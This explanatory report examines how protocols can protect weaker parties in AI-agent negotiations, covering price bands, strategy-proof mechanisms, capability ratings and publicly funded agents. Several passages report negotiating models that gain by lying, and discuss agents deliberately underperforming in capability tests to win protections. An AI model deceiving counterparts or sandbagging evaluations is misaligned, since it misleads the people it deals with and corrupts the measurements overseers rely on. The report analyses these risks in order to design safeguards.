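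Bands may be the wrong tool when sales in one market raise demand in another, as when a toy craze spreads from one country to another. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers*, show that floors and ceilings are generally inefficient in such cases, because the best price cuts depend on how strongly each market influences the others. In their model, a cap on the firm's average price always increases consumers' total gains. But it wouldn't necessarily protect the weakest consumers. A dealer whose average price was capped at 80 could charge good hagglers 70 and poor ones 90, while a band from 75 to 85 would rule out both prices.

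### From a band to a single price

The narrower the band, the less bargaining skill affects the price. If both limits are 80, each side can only accept or refuse, as with a price tag in a shop, and the bicycle seller gets 80 however skilled the buyer's agent is.

A narrower band also stops more sales. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and every sale that the band allows goes ahead. The share of the possible surplus that remains is then 1 − (*L*/100)³ − (1 − *U*/100)³.

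| Band | Most that skill can move the price | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 25 to 75 | 50 | 97% |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 87% |
| 50 only | 0 | 75% |

Halving the range of prices reduces the surplus by only 3%, but removing the last 20 reduces it by another 12 percentage points. If these assumptions are roughly right for a market, a fairly wide band prevents the worst prices with little loss of surplus, and a fixed price is worth the larger loss mainly where the gap in skill is large.

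A fixed price, like a mediator's final proposal, also makes it safe for both sides to answer honestly, because neither side's answer can change the price. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof, meaning that telling the truth is best for each side whatever the other does. The weaker party still has to know how much it values the item, but it doesn't have to bluff or guess what the other side is thinking.

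### The sales that honesty costs

The table above overstates the benefits of wide bands because it assumes that haggling closes every sale a band allows. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules this out when each side knows only its own limit and the ranges of possible limits overlap.

The difficulty is paying people enough to be honest. If the protocol charges the buyer the seller's limit, he has no reason to understate his own, because it doesn't affect the price he pays. Paying the seller the buyer's limit keeps her honest in the same way. In the bicycle sale, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 100. Each would gain 40, but the sale creates only 40 in total, so someone else would have to contribute the other 40. Any payment rule that keeps both sides honest must rely on a subsidy, force people to take part or give up some worthwhile sales.

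When both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best voluntary scheme without a subsidy keeps about 84% of the surplus. It completes a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. One way to run it is to have both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this procedure in 1983. In its best-known equilibrium, a seller with limit *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 25, and a buyer with limit *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 8.33.

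In the bicycle sale, the seller would ask for 65, the buyer would offer 75, and the price would be 70. The scheme completes more valuable sales than a fixed price does, including this one, because the seller would refuse a fixed price of 50. But it rewards people who know how much to exaggerate, since an honest seller who asked for 60 would get only 67.50.

The protocol could instead call for true limits and exaggerate them automatically. Honesty would then be each side's best choice on average, but only if the other side was also honest and the protocol's assumptions about how limits vary in that market were correct. A party with better data might notice that those assumptions were wrong and profit by lying. Better data about the other side doesn't help at a fixed price.

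### Choosing a fair fixed price

A fixed price removes the advantage of bargaining skill but can still favour one side. One way to choose the price is to give each side the same fraction of its ideal gain, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition that Babaioff and colleagues apply to trade. A side's ideal gain is the most it could get on average under any truthful rules that the other side would accept.

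In their example, a good is worth nothing to the seller and anywhere from 0 to 1 to the buyer. The fair price was 0.2, which gave each side 64% of its ideal. At a posted price *p*, the seller expects *p*(1 − *p*) and the buyer expects (1 − *p*)²/2. Setting the two sides' fractions of their ideals equal gives 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)², which yields the price of 0.2.

Together they gain 0.48 out of a possible 0.5, or 96%. The other 4% is lost on buyers who value the good at less than 0.2. This loss matches the *L*²/200 formula for a floor of 20 on the scale from 0 to 100. A price of one third would give both sides the same expected gain but keep only 89% of the possible gain.

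Requiring equal gains can waste far more surplus in markets where a few buyers have very high values. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the good at *p* or more is 1/*p*, up to a maximum value of 1,000. The seller then expects to earn at most 1 from any posted price. With equal gains, the two sides together expect at most 2, although the average buyer values the good at about 7.9. Preventing the buyer from gaining more than the seller would therefore waste about three quarters of the possible surplus.

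Babaioff and colleagues prove that equal fractions never need to do this badly. There is always a truthful rule that gives both sides the same fraction of their ideals and keeps at least half of the gains that the best truthful rule could achieve. Their rule picks at random who makes a final offer. If the seller makes it with probability λ, she gets at least a fraction λ of her ideal on average, and the buyer gets at least 1 − λ of his. The rule sets λ so that the two fractions are equal. Either λ or 1 − λ is at least one half, so one side gets at least half of its ideal and, since the fractions are equal, so does the other. The two ideals add up to at least the total gains under any truthful rule, so the two sides together keep at least half of the best total.

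No better guarantee is possible for every market, even if the good is worth nothing to the seller. In that setting, however, a fixed price does much better under common assumptions about buyers:

| Assumption about buyers' values | Share of gains that a fair rule can guarantee | Share that no fair rule can guarantee to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Regular | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Monotone hazard rate | 91.3% | 94.4% |

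Values are regular if each extra buyer the seller reaches by lowering the price adds less revenue than the one before. The stricter condition, a monotone hazard rate, means that as the price rises, the remaining buyers never become less likely to drop out at the next small increase. The uniform distribution in the example meets both conditions. The same guarantees would hold if a regulator let a monopolist choose its own rules, provided the rules were truthful and gave both sides equal fractions.

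This fairness applies only on average, before anyone knows what the good is worth to a particular buyer. At a price of 0.2, a buyer who values it at 0.25 gains 0.05 and the seller gains 0.2. Babaioff and colleagues show that requiring equal fractions in every sale can rule out trade altogether. Equal fractions also give more to the side whose ideal is larger, so a party whose position allows only small gains will get little.

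The choice of fairness rule matters more with many buyers. Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still keeps at least half of the possible value, while the Nash solution may keep almost none. The Nash solution multiplies the gains of the seller and every buyer, so in a large market the single seller has very little influence on the result.

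### When several people want the same thing

A fixed price can attract more buyers than there are goods. If ten people would pay 80 for the bicycle and the first to accept gets it, the fastest agent wins, so computing power becomes an advantage again. The protocol needs a rule for choosing among the buyers, and a badly designed rule will also reward skill.

Public schools have long faced this problem, since their price is fixed at zero. Until 2005, Boston filled as many places as possible with families' first choices before it considered their second choices. Suppose three schools have one place each, and three children all prefer North to South and South to East. Ana has the highest priority at North, and Ben has priority over Cara at South. Ben's parents list the schools honestly. Cara's parents realise that Ana will get North, so they put South first. Ana gets North and Cara gets South.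 By the time the city considers Ben's second choice, South is full, so he goes to East despite his priority.

Boston then adopted deferred acceptance, a procedure in which every place stays provisional until the end. After North turns Ben down, he applies to South and displaces Cara, who goes to East. Cara's parents can't prevent this by changing their list.

The economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez compared the two systems in 2008, using a model where some families answer honestly and others strategically. In equilibrium under the old system, honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones. Every strategic family does at least as well in the old system's best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance, so skilled participants have a reason to oppose the change, as skilled hagglers do with price tags. Some honest families may also lose from the change, because the old system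 could give them places ahead of other honest families who had ranked the school lower.

Strategy-proof rules also ignore how strongly people want something. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda argued in 2011 that when families rank schools similarly, Boston's old system can do better than a strategy-proof one because the families who care most about a popular school can take a risk on it. Free bargaining has a similar advantage over a fixed price, since a buyer who badly wants the bicycle can offer more.

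### What stays open to skill

Someone has to choose the price or the band, and the stronger side will try to influence that choice. In France, trade bodies that represent farmers, processors and retailers negotiate the cost indicators. This moves the bargaining from individual farms to national organisations, which probably helps farmers because their representatives are experienced negotiators. But an error or a concession affects every contract that uses the indicator.

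A skilled bargainer can also change what the price includes. If the bicycle can't sell for less than 75, a buyer who would have haggled it down to 63 can ask for a lock and lights that are worth 12 to the seller, which leaves the seller no better off than a sale at 63. A seller who faces a price ceiling can leave out the same accessories or skip a repair. To prevent this, a protocol has to specify quality, delivery, returns and extras as well as the price, which is easier for a standard product than for a used bicycle.

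French food retailing shows how hard it is to protect only part of a price. EGalim 2 also bars retailers from haggling over the part of a food supplier's price that covers farm ingredients. The 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale found that suppliers and retailers mostly observe this rule but haggle over energy, packaging and transport instead. Even for long-life milk, the farm ingredient makes up less than half of the supplier's price, and for highly processed foods less than 15%. A supplier that loses money on packaging has less left to pay farmers.

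Suppliers can hire an independent third party to certify that the negotiation did not cover the cost of farm ingredients. Inspectors found cases in which the final price had risen by less than those costs. In these cases, the suppliers had provided statements, at the retailers' request, that the negotiation had concerned other costs. Certification costs a supplier about €50,000, so mostly large manufacturers use it.

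## Measuring the capability gap and narrowing it

A price band applies to every pair of bargainers, including equals who would have done better without it. A protocol could instead apply safeguards only when one side is clearly outmatched, and tighten them as the capability gap grows. It would need to estimate that gap before the talks begin.

### From chess ratings to shares of the surplus

The best-known way to compare competitors who have never met comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed a system that gives each player a number. The difference *d* between two players' numbers predicts the higher-rated player's score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

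expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. After each game, both ratings move by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 20, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

Wins and losses are a poor measure of bargaining performance, because both sides can gain from the same deal. The winner could be defined as whoever gets more than half of the surplus, but then a bicycle buyer who pays 79 would count the same as one who pays 63. A negotiator who took 90% of the surplus half the time and 45% otherwise would win only half of its negotiations, yet earn about a third more than one who won every time with 51%.

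Using the share of the surplus as the score solves that problem. A buyer with a 200-point lead would expect 76% of the surplus and pay 69.60 for the bicycle. The buyer who pays 63 bargains as if he had a lead of about 440 points. But Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. If two players start level, the constant is 32 and each beats the other once, whoever won the second game ends up about 3 points ahead. Giving later games more weight makes some sense for people, whose form changes, but less for a fixed version of an AI model.

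Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, avoid both problems with a model that fits all the results together. They started with 326 language models and kept 13, which negotiated a service quote, a job offer and a licensing deal adapted from business-school exercises. Each pair of models played both roles, and the researchers balanced who spoke first. The first agent's expected share of the surplus is

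μ = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γ*x* + φ.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' skills, γ is the advantage of speaking first, and φ is the advantage of the first agent's role in that exercise. The variable *x* is 1 if the first agent speaks first and −1 if the second does. Actual shares vary around μ in a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent is 0.5 ahead in skill, its role is worth 0.3 and speaking first is worth 0.1. It can expect 71% of the surplus, which means a price of about 71.50. If the agents were equally skilled, the buyer would still expect 60% and pay about 76. The skill gap therefore costs the seller about 4.50, and the rest of her shortfall from 80 comes from her role and from speaking second.

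You can tell little about an agent's skill from one negotiation. If shares typically vary by 15 percentage points around their average, telling an agent that averages 55% from one that averages 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 36 negotiations, a record that a new agent doesn't have.

The formula also needs testing. An earlier version of *PieArena* used a different statistical model and rated GPT-5, ranked first, only 0.006 above ERNIE-4.5, ranked last. Its formula implied that the two should split the surplus almost equally, yet GPT-5 averaged 58% of the surplus across its negotiations and ERNIE-4.5 averaged 40%. A marketplace should check that its ratings predict actual splits before using them to trigger any protection.

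### What one number leaves out

A single rating treats an agent as equally skilled in every negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 54% of the surplus across the three exercises, the fourth-best result, but only 45% when price was the only issue, which ranked eleventh. The role term doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for the advantage a role gives every agent, and some models are unusually good in one role. A single number also can't describe a model like GPT-4.1, which often broke its limit against o3 but hardly ever against other opponents.

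Ratings based on shares also leave out failed talks, which produce no surplus to share. ERNIE-4.5 reached a deal in 79% of its negotiations, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 96.5%.

After specialised training, a model's size and general ability can be poor guides to how well it bargains. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it didn't, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The model first learned to open so low that sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again without losing deals, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion. In one example with a budget of $56, the untrained model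 opened at $50 and paid the full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

On 128 new products, the trained model scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the test. In the deals it closed, the trained model kept 84% of the surplus, equivalent to paying about 66 for the bicycle. GPT-5.4 kept 44%, or a price of about 82.

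With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model also did better as a buyer than GPT-5.4 did, scoring 0.41 to 0.18. But it closed only 75% of these deals, compared with GPT-5.4's 91%, so its toughness lost some sales for both sides. The paper also gives these two scores as each model's share in completed deals, which can't be right if failed talks score zero. The trained model is well ahead either way. Liu and colleagues tested it only as a buyer and only on price, so its advantage may not carry over to selling or to deals with several issues.

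A party may also hide its strength if a low rating brings protection. It could negotiate badly on purpose while the protocol is rating it, or submit a weak agent for testing and then use a strong one. Basing ratings on real deals makes the first trick more expensive. If a company deliberately loses 10 on each of 20 deals and then gains 10 from protection on every later deal, it breaks even after 20 more. That would deter an occasional seller but not a company with thousands of customers. The protocol could make the first trick less profitable by letting ratings rise quickly and fall slowly. It would need proof of which agent is running to prevent the second.

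Even an honest rating of an agent doesn't capture how many agents each side has. Sharp and colleagues count speed, reliability, behavioural tendencies and access to tools and private databases as parts of an agent's quality, but treat the number of agents as a separate source of advantage. A buyer who sends 100 average agents to question 100 sellers may learn more about prices than a buyer with one excellent agent. The researchers suggest tracking the gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks and in controlled negotiations. A regulator could then see whether the gap is growing across a market, even if nobody can reliably rate a particular pair of agents.

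### Better tools for a weaker agent

A protocol can also include measures to narrow the gap itself. Zhu, Cui and colleagues added scaffolding, which is software built around a model without changing the model. One module tracks the talks and infers what the other side wants, and another sets goals and tactics for each round. They tested it by having copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with six issues.

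| Negotiators | Share of possible joint gain, without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Business students | 87% | – |

The gains were large for the first three models, but GPT-5's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Several models did significantly worse than the students without scaffolding, but none did with it.

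These figures measure the two sides' combined gains, not how they divided them. When different models negotiated with one another in the three exercises, scaffolding raised ERNIE-4.5's average share from 40% to 47%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 48% to 43% and GPT-5's rose from 58% to 60%. The gap between the highest and lowest averages widened from 18 to 23 percentage points. A tool that both sides have raises the weaker side's share only if it helps that side more. The comparison doesn't show what a weak agent would gain if it alone had the scaffolding, which is the case that matters most for a protocol designed to help one side.

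Scaffolding can also introduce errors. GPT-4.1 accepted deals worse than its alternative in 2.2% of cases without scaffolding and 7% with it, possibly because the extra text made the numbers harder to track. A scaffolded agent therefore still needs code that checks deals against its limit.

A weaker agent can catch up without becoming more dishonest. In *PieArena*, models got a larger share when they lied more than their opponents, but always lying rather than never lying was associated with a gain of only about 3 percentage points.

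### Help that people leave unused

People can be the weaker side too, even with training. At the end of a business-school negotiation course, students haggled with GPT-5 over the price of a property, and GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus. In a later exercise, a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 54% and GPT-5 took 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on such deals, but the exercise was also different, so the coaching may not explain the better result.

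Giving people a capable agent helps only if they use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour had a different private value for each person, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help, all of which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change.
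- The Coach commented on a move the player had already planned.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

The researchers call the underlying agent superhuman because groups made up entirely of these agents achieved 59.5% of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study. They didn't tell participants about this advantage. Participants used the help for only 43–55% of their offers and 26–29% of their responses to other people's offers. When they consulted the Advisor about an offer, they sent its recommendation unchanged 71% of the time.

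Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible surplus than the all-human groups, while the Advisor added less than 1 point and the Coach about 3. The Delegate result was statistically significant on its own but not after correction for testing three kinds of help. For another game, 44% of participants said they would choose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI. Many who favoured the Advisor liked keeping control.

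People who never used the Delegate for an offer also seemed to benefit when others in their game could. They averaged 21.8% of their group's possible surplus, compared with 17.9% in the all-human groups and 20.1% for Delegate users. People often proposed cautious one-for-one swaps, whereas the Delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that were worth more to the recipient. The apparent benefit was also not significant after correction. If it holds up, a weaker party may gain from a skilled counterpart when there are better trades to find, but haggling over price offers few of those.

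Participants may have been reasonable not to use the help, since they didn't know how good it was and its advantage was modest. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, treat the use of agents as a trade-off between decision quality and the effort saved. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that people might use the help more if the interface showed the agent's confidence or what other choices would have led to, or gave users a short time to veto the Delegate's moves, but they haven't tested these changes. Because everyone in a game had the same help, the study can't show whether giving an agent to one unassisted person would protect them from two assisted ones.

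### Publicly funded agents

Some people will not have access to a good agent. Krier proposes that governments or philanthropies fund baseline agents for people on low incomes, similar to public defenders for people who can't afford a lawyer. People could instead receive vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, or credits for computing power, and choose their own provider.

Krier considers two ways to ration the support. Targeted subsidies would cover healthcare, education and democratic decisions, for example, but not disputes over garage parking. A general allowance would let people decide for themselves what matters, so officials wouldn't have to define essential services. Krier thinks a mixture might work best. A general allowance could help with ordinary bargaining, such as selling a bicycle, where a targeted scheme probably wouldn't.

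Sharp and colleagues discuss a broader idea, universal basic agency, under which access to an agent counts as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their goals in life. On this view, justice requires useful agents and people who are able to use them, not just formal access. The researchers leave open how good the agents must be, and whether a government should run its own agent or subsidise private ones. They warn that a single public provider could weaken competition and lock users in. Poorer users may also depend more heavily on their agents, so a fault or interruption would hurt them more.

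### Matching agents of similar ability

Another proposal is to keep badly mismatched agents apart, using credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* credits this idea to two 2025 papers: *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan, Wei and colleagues. It also says that a solution probably won't come easily.

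Suppose a marketplace lets two agents negotiate only if their ratings are within 100 points, and the ratings predict how the surplus is split. The weaker side can then expect at least 36% of it. For the bicycle seller, that means an expected gain of at least 14.40 and a price of at least 74.40, just below the bottom of a 75–85 band. Unlike the band, the rule provides this minimum only on average, but it doesn't require anyone to know a reasonable price for a bicycle.

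*AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' identities, includes a sample credential in which an issuer certifies that an agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general test of agents. The signed file also gives separate scores for skills such as planning and using a shopping site. None of these scores measures bargaining, so the credential would not have shown what training did for Liu and colleagues' buyer. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes certificates that give a capability tier, the auditor's identity and an expiry date. It also proposes retesting an agent whenever its behaviour departs from its certified record. Retesting could expose an agent that underperformed in an earlier test, but according to the paper, no formal procedure yet exists for renewing or suspending such certificates. Chan and colleagues also ask how to verify that a certificate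 belongs to the agent on the other side and what recourse people have if the certificate is wrong.

Matching also prevents some good trades. If the only person who wants the bicycle has a much stronger agent, the seller loses the sale. Two weak agents may divide a deal fairly but produce a smaller joint gain. In the job-offer exercise, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75% of the possible joint gain, or about 38% each on an even split. If a stronger partner raised the total to the 96% that two copies of GPT-5 achieved, the Gemini user would need only 39% of that total to do just as well.

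A large company has no customers of equal strength, so a strict matching rule would require it to use a weaker agent or stop selling to most people. Credentials could also cause harm if counterparts can read them, since a low score identifies an easy target. The marketplace could avoid this by keeping scores private and telling each side only whether the match is allowed.

### When the best agents keep improving

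A minimum quality of representation doesn't limit how far behind the weaker side can fall. If a public agent stays the same while the best private agents improve, and Elo differences continue to predict shares of the surplus, people using the public agent will get a smaller share when they bargain against those private agents.

| Lead of the best agent | Share left for the public agent | Seller's gain on the bicycle |
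|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 24% | 9.60 |
| 400 points | 9% | 3.60 |
| 600 points | 3% | 1.20 |

The public agent might still be excellent at filling in forms and comparing prices, so it could meet the aims of universal basic agency while its users got less and less from bargaining. To limit that loss, a guarantee would have to set the baseline relative to the best agents in use, for example by requiring the public agent to stay within 100 points of them.

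Krier replies that costs will fall towards zero as the technology becomes a commodity, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. How much this narrows the gap depends on how quickly cheap agents catch up. If the best agents cost 100 times as much to run as the public one, and the cost of any given level of ability falls tenfold each year, the public agent will stay two years behind. If the best agents gain 100 rating points a year, the gap will stay at 200 points. In this example, falling costs stop the gap from growing, but they close it only if progress at the top slows. The gap grows again if wealthy users keep increasing their spending.

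Core intelligence may also become cheap while other advantages remain. Sharp and colleagues point out that companies that control databases and software platforms can still restrict what an agent can do. They also expect premium tiers to keep a lead in the most valuable uses, although a cheaper agent may be good enough for many tasks if extra ability brings diminishing benefits.

Bargaining may be one of those tasks, because a weaker agent can sometimes protect itself just by being stubborn. When Liu and colleagues told the seller to refuse nearly all offers, their trained buyer's score fell from 0.77 to 0.12, even though the seller's underlying model was no more capable. GPT-5.4's score as a buyer fell to about zero. The instruction worked much better than requests for aggressive tactics did in Project Deal, partly because the buyers in this simulation had no other seller to go to. A stubborn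 agent also has to know which price to hold out for, or it will lose worthwhile sales.

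## Simplifying, refusing or escalating when the gap is too large

Even with publicly funded agents and matching rules, some negotiations will start with one side badly outclassed. A protocol that detects this can simplify the negotiation so that skill matters less, refuse to make a deal binding until the weaker side has proper help, or escalate the deal to someone with the authority to reject it. Each response adds expense, causes delay or prevents some deals, so the right choice depends on how much harm the gap would otherwise cause.

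### Weighing the loss against the remedy

Suppose the gap costs the weaker side 10% of the value of each trade. It loses $2 on a $20 purchase, which is worth preventing only if prevention is almost free. On a $50,000 contract it loses $5,000, which can justify paying someone to check the terms.

More generally, let *V* be the value of the deal and *g* the fraction of it that the weaker side loses because of the gap. If a response prevents a fraction *e* of that loss and costs *c*, the weaker side gains *egV* − *c*. Suppose a fixed price prevents the whole loss but costs 7% of the deal's value, because some good sales fall through and standard terms fit some deals badly. A human reviewer charges $200 and prevents half the loss. An adviser who represents the weaker side throughout charges $2,000 and prevents 80% of the loss.

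| Response | Gain on a $20 deal | Gain on a $50,000 deal | Gain on a $200,000 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify to a fixed price | $0.60 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Escalate to a reviewer | −$199 | $2,300 | $9,800 |
| Refuse without an adviser | −$1,998.40 | $2,000 | $14,000 |

With these invented figures, the fixed price is best up to $10,000, review is best from there to $60,000, and an adviser is best above that. These ranges change with how much the gap costs the weaker side. If it costs only 5%, the fixed price does more harm than good, and free negotiation is best up to $8,000. If it costs 20%, the fixed price is best up to about $67,000, because a reviewer would still miss half of that larger loss.

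AI could make review worthwhile for much smaller deals. A reviewer that cost 20 cents and still caught half of a 10% loss would be better than the fixed price for any deal above $10. But a reviewer built on the same model as the weak agent might well miss the same mistakes.

The formula counts only average losses in money. A company can absorb a $5,000 loss that would force a family out of its home, so a protocol should give extra weight to losses that people can't recover from. It should also allow for error in *g*, since estimates of a capability gap are imprecise.

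### Fewer issues, then fewer prices

The mildest way to simplify a negotiation is to reduce the number of issues. When a contract covers price, delivery, warranty and payment date, skilled negotiators can trade what matters little to them for what matters a lot. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI agents don't do this reliably. Agents that knew what the other side valued described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but their results didn't reliably improve. They often conceded what the other side wanted without getting enough of what they themselves valued most. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

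Each extra issue gives such an agent another chance to make a bad trade. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent agrees to deliver the bicycle, which costs her 5, in return for 2 more on the price. Excluding delivery from the talks would save her 3. But if delivery is worth 8 to the buyer, excluding it also gives up a joint gain of 3, which a better agent could have shared. The protocol also needs a default, such as collection by the buyer, for every issue it removes, and whoever writes the defaults can favour one side.

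The next step is a price band, and the last is a fixed price. Each step can block more sales that are worth making, so the protocol should go only as far as the gap requires. If Elo-style ratings predict how the surplus is split, the protocol could allow free negotiation for leads of up to 100 points, leave only the price negotiable up to 200, and impose a price band up to 400. Beyond that, where the weaker side would expect about 9% of the surplus or less, it could fix the price.

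The protocol should specify before the talks begin whether to simplify, refuse or escalate. If the seller could demand a fixed price of 80 at any point, she would haggle first and demand it only when she expected to get less. The fixed price would then protect her from low prices without protecting the buyer from high ones.

Simplifying the conversation can also help the wrong side. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's mid-tier and flagship Gemini models, the seller's share rose instead. A marketplace that banned chat to protect sellers from persuasion would have hurt sellers in the GPT-5-mini negotiations. Liang and Xu tested only one kind of simplification, and the full sequence from free negotiation to a fixed offer remains untested.

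### Accepting an unfair offer only some of the time

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the stronger side leaves little to simplify. If an agent accepts anything better than no deal, it invites the worst possible offer. Rejecting every unfair offer discourages such offers, but the agent gets nothing whenever it receives one.

In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle course, accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Yudkowsky has since described a version that relies on chance.

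Suppose two sides are dividing 10 and the fair share is 5. If the proposer offers *x*, it keeps 10 − *x*. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*), so the proposer expects to get just under 5 on average.

| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 |
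| 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 |

The responder always accepts an offer of 5, so the proposer gains nothing by offering less. The responder still gets something from most unfair offers. It should reduce its probability of accepting by slightly more as offers get worse, so that a greedier proposer always does worse.

In the bicycle sale, the fair gain is 20 each. A buyer who offers 63 would gain 37, so the seller's agent should accept with a probability just under 20/37, or 54%. The agent should accept offers closer to the fair price more often, so a buyer who honestly believes that 75 is fair would succeed about 80% of the time.

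The rule works only if the proposer believes the responder will follow it. Once the proposer offers 4, the responder gets 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it always has an incentive to accept. A protocol could enforce the rule by having code outside the agent make the random draw and block the deal when the draw calls for refusal.

A refusal also has to end the talks. Otherwise the buyer could offer 63, then raise his offer to 80 only if the seller refused, and he would expect to gain about 29 instead of 20. But ending the talks shuts out a buyer with a good reason to improve his offer, such as learning that the bicycle is newer than he thought.

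The seller also needs to know the size of the surplus. If she thinks the buyer's limit is 80 when it is really 100, she will think that a fair gain is 10 and that he gains only 17 at a price of 63. She will accept that price 59% of the time, so he can expect to gain almost 22, which makes the low offer worthwhile. If she instead thinks his limit is 100 when it is really 70, she will lose good deals, because she will reject his fair offer of 65 about 43% of the time.

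The rule is weaker still in a large market. A buyer who offers 63 to sellers who follow the rule, one after another, will need about two attempts on average to find one who accepts, and will then gain 37 minus whatever he spends on searching. A powerful buyer can also commit himself first, for example by sending an agent with no authority to pay more than 63. The seller's rule treats that offer like any other, so the sale fails 46% of the time, which a large company can withstand more easily than she can. The rule is best suited to two parties who need each other and know what is at stake. It has a clear mathematical basis, but its use by AI agents in a real market is untested.

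### No binding deal without advice

A protocol can also refuse to make a deal binding until the weaker side has had help. In Great Britain, the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies this approach to workers who settle disputes with their employers. An agreement to give up a claim under the Act is void unless a conciliation officer has been involved or the agreement meets several conditions:

- It is in writing, concerns the particular claim, names the worker's adviser and states that it meets the conditions.
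- An independent adviser has explained its terms and effect, especially how it affects the worker's ability to go to an employment tribunal.
- The adviser has insurance or professional indemnity in case the advice causes the worker a loss.

The adviser can be a lawyer, or someone whom a trade union or advice centre has certified as competent. The adviser can't work for the employer or act for it in the matter, and an advice centre can't charge the worker.

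The Act protects every worker, including an experienced lawyer leaving a small firm, so nobody has to measure bargaining skill. A worker who had no advice can still bring the claim, which gives the employer good reason to make sure the worker gets advice.

An agent marketplace could adopt a similar rule for large consumer contracts. An agent that the seller supplied would not count as independent, and one from a marketplace that earns its fees from sellers probably shouldn't either. Someone would also have to insure the advice, which may be difficult until insurers have records of how often such agents are wrong.

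Advice doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome. The adviser has to explain the terms and their effect, but the Act doesn't require the adviser to find the amount fair, so a worker whose claim is worth £12,000 can still settle it for £4,000.

English law has a similar safeguard for people who guarantee a partner's debts. It comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) restates the steps, using the example of a wife who guarantees her husband's debts:

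1. The bank tells the wife directly that it needs a solicitor's written confirmation that she has had the transaction explained to her. It also tells her that she won't be able to dispute the transaction later.
2. The bank asks her to choose a solicitor. She can use her husband's, but the bank should ask whether she would prefer someone else.
3. The bank provides information about her husband's finances. If he refuses to allow this, the transaction can't go ahead.
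4. The bank waits for her response and the solicitor's confirmation before it proceeds.

If the bank skips these steps and the husband obtained her consent through undue influence, she may be able to have the guarantee set aside. The steps reduce that risk but don't remove it, because she may understand a bad deal and still sign it. Estates Gazette explains that the solicitor's usual duty is to try to make sure she understands the nature and effect of the transaction.

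### A simple test or a careful one

The central question in the Waller-Edwards case was when a bank has to take these steps. Catherine Waller-Edwards had a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and savings of £150,000 when she began a relationship with a builder, Nicholas Bishop, in 2011. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building. In 2013 the couple borrowed £384,000 against that house. The bank knew that £39,500 of the money, about 10%, would pay off his car loan and credit card.

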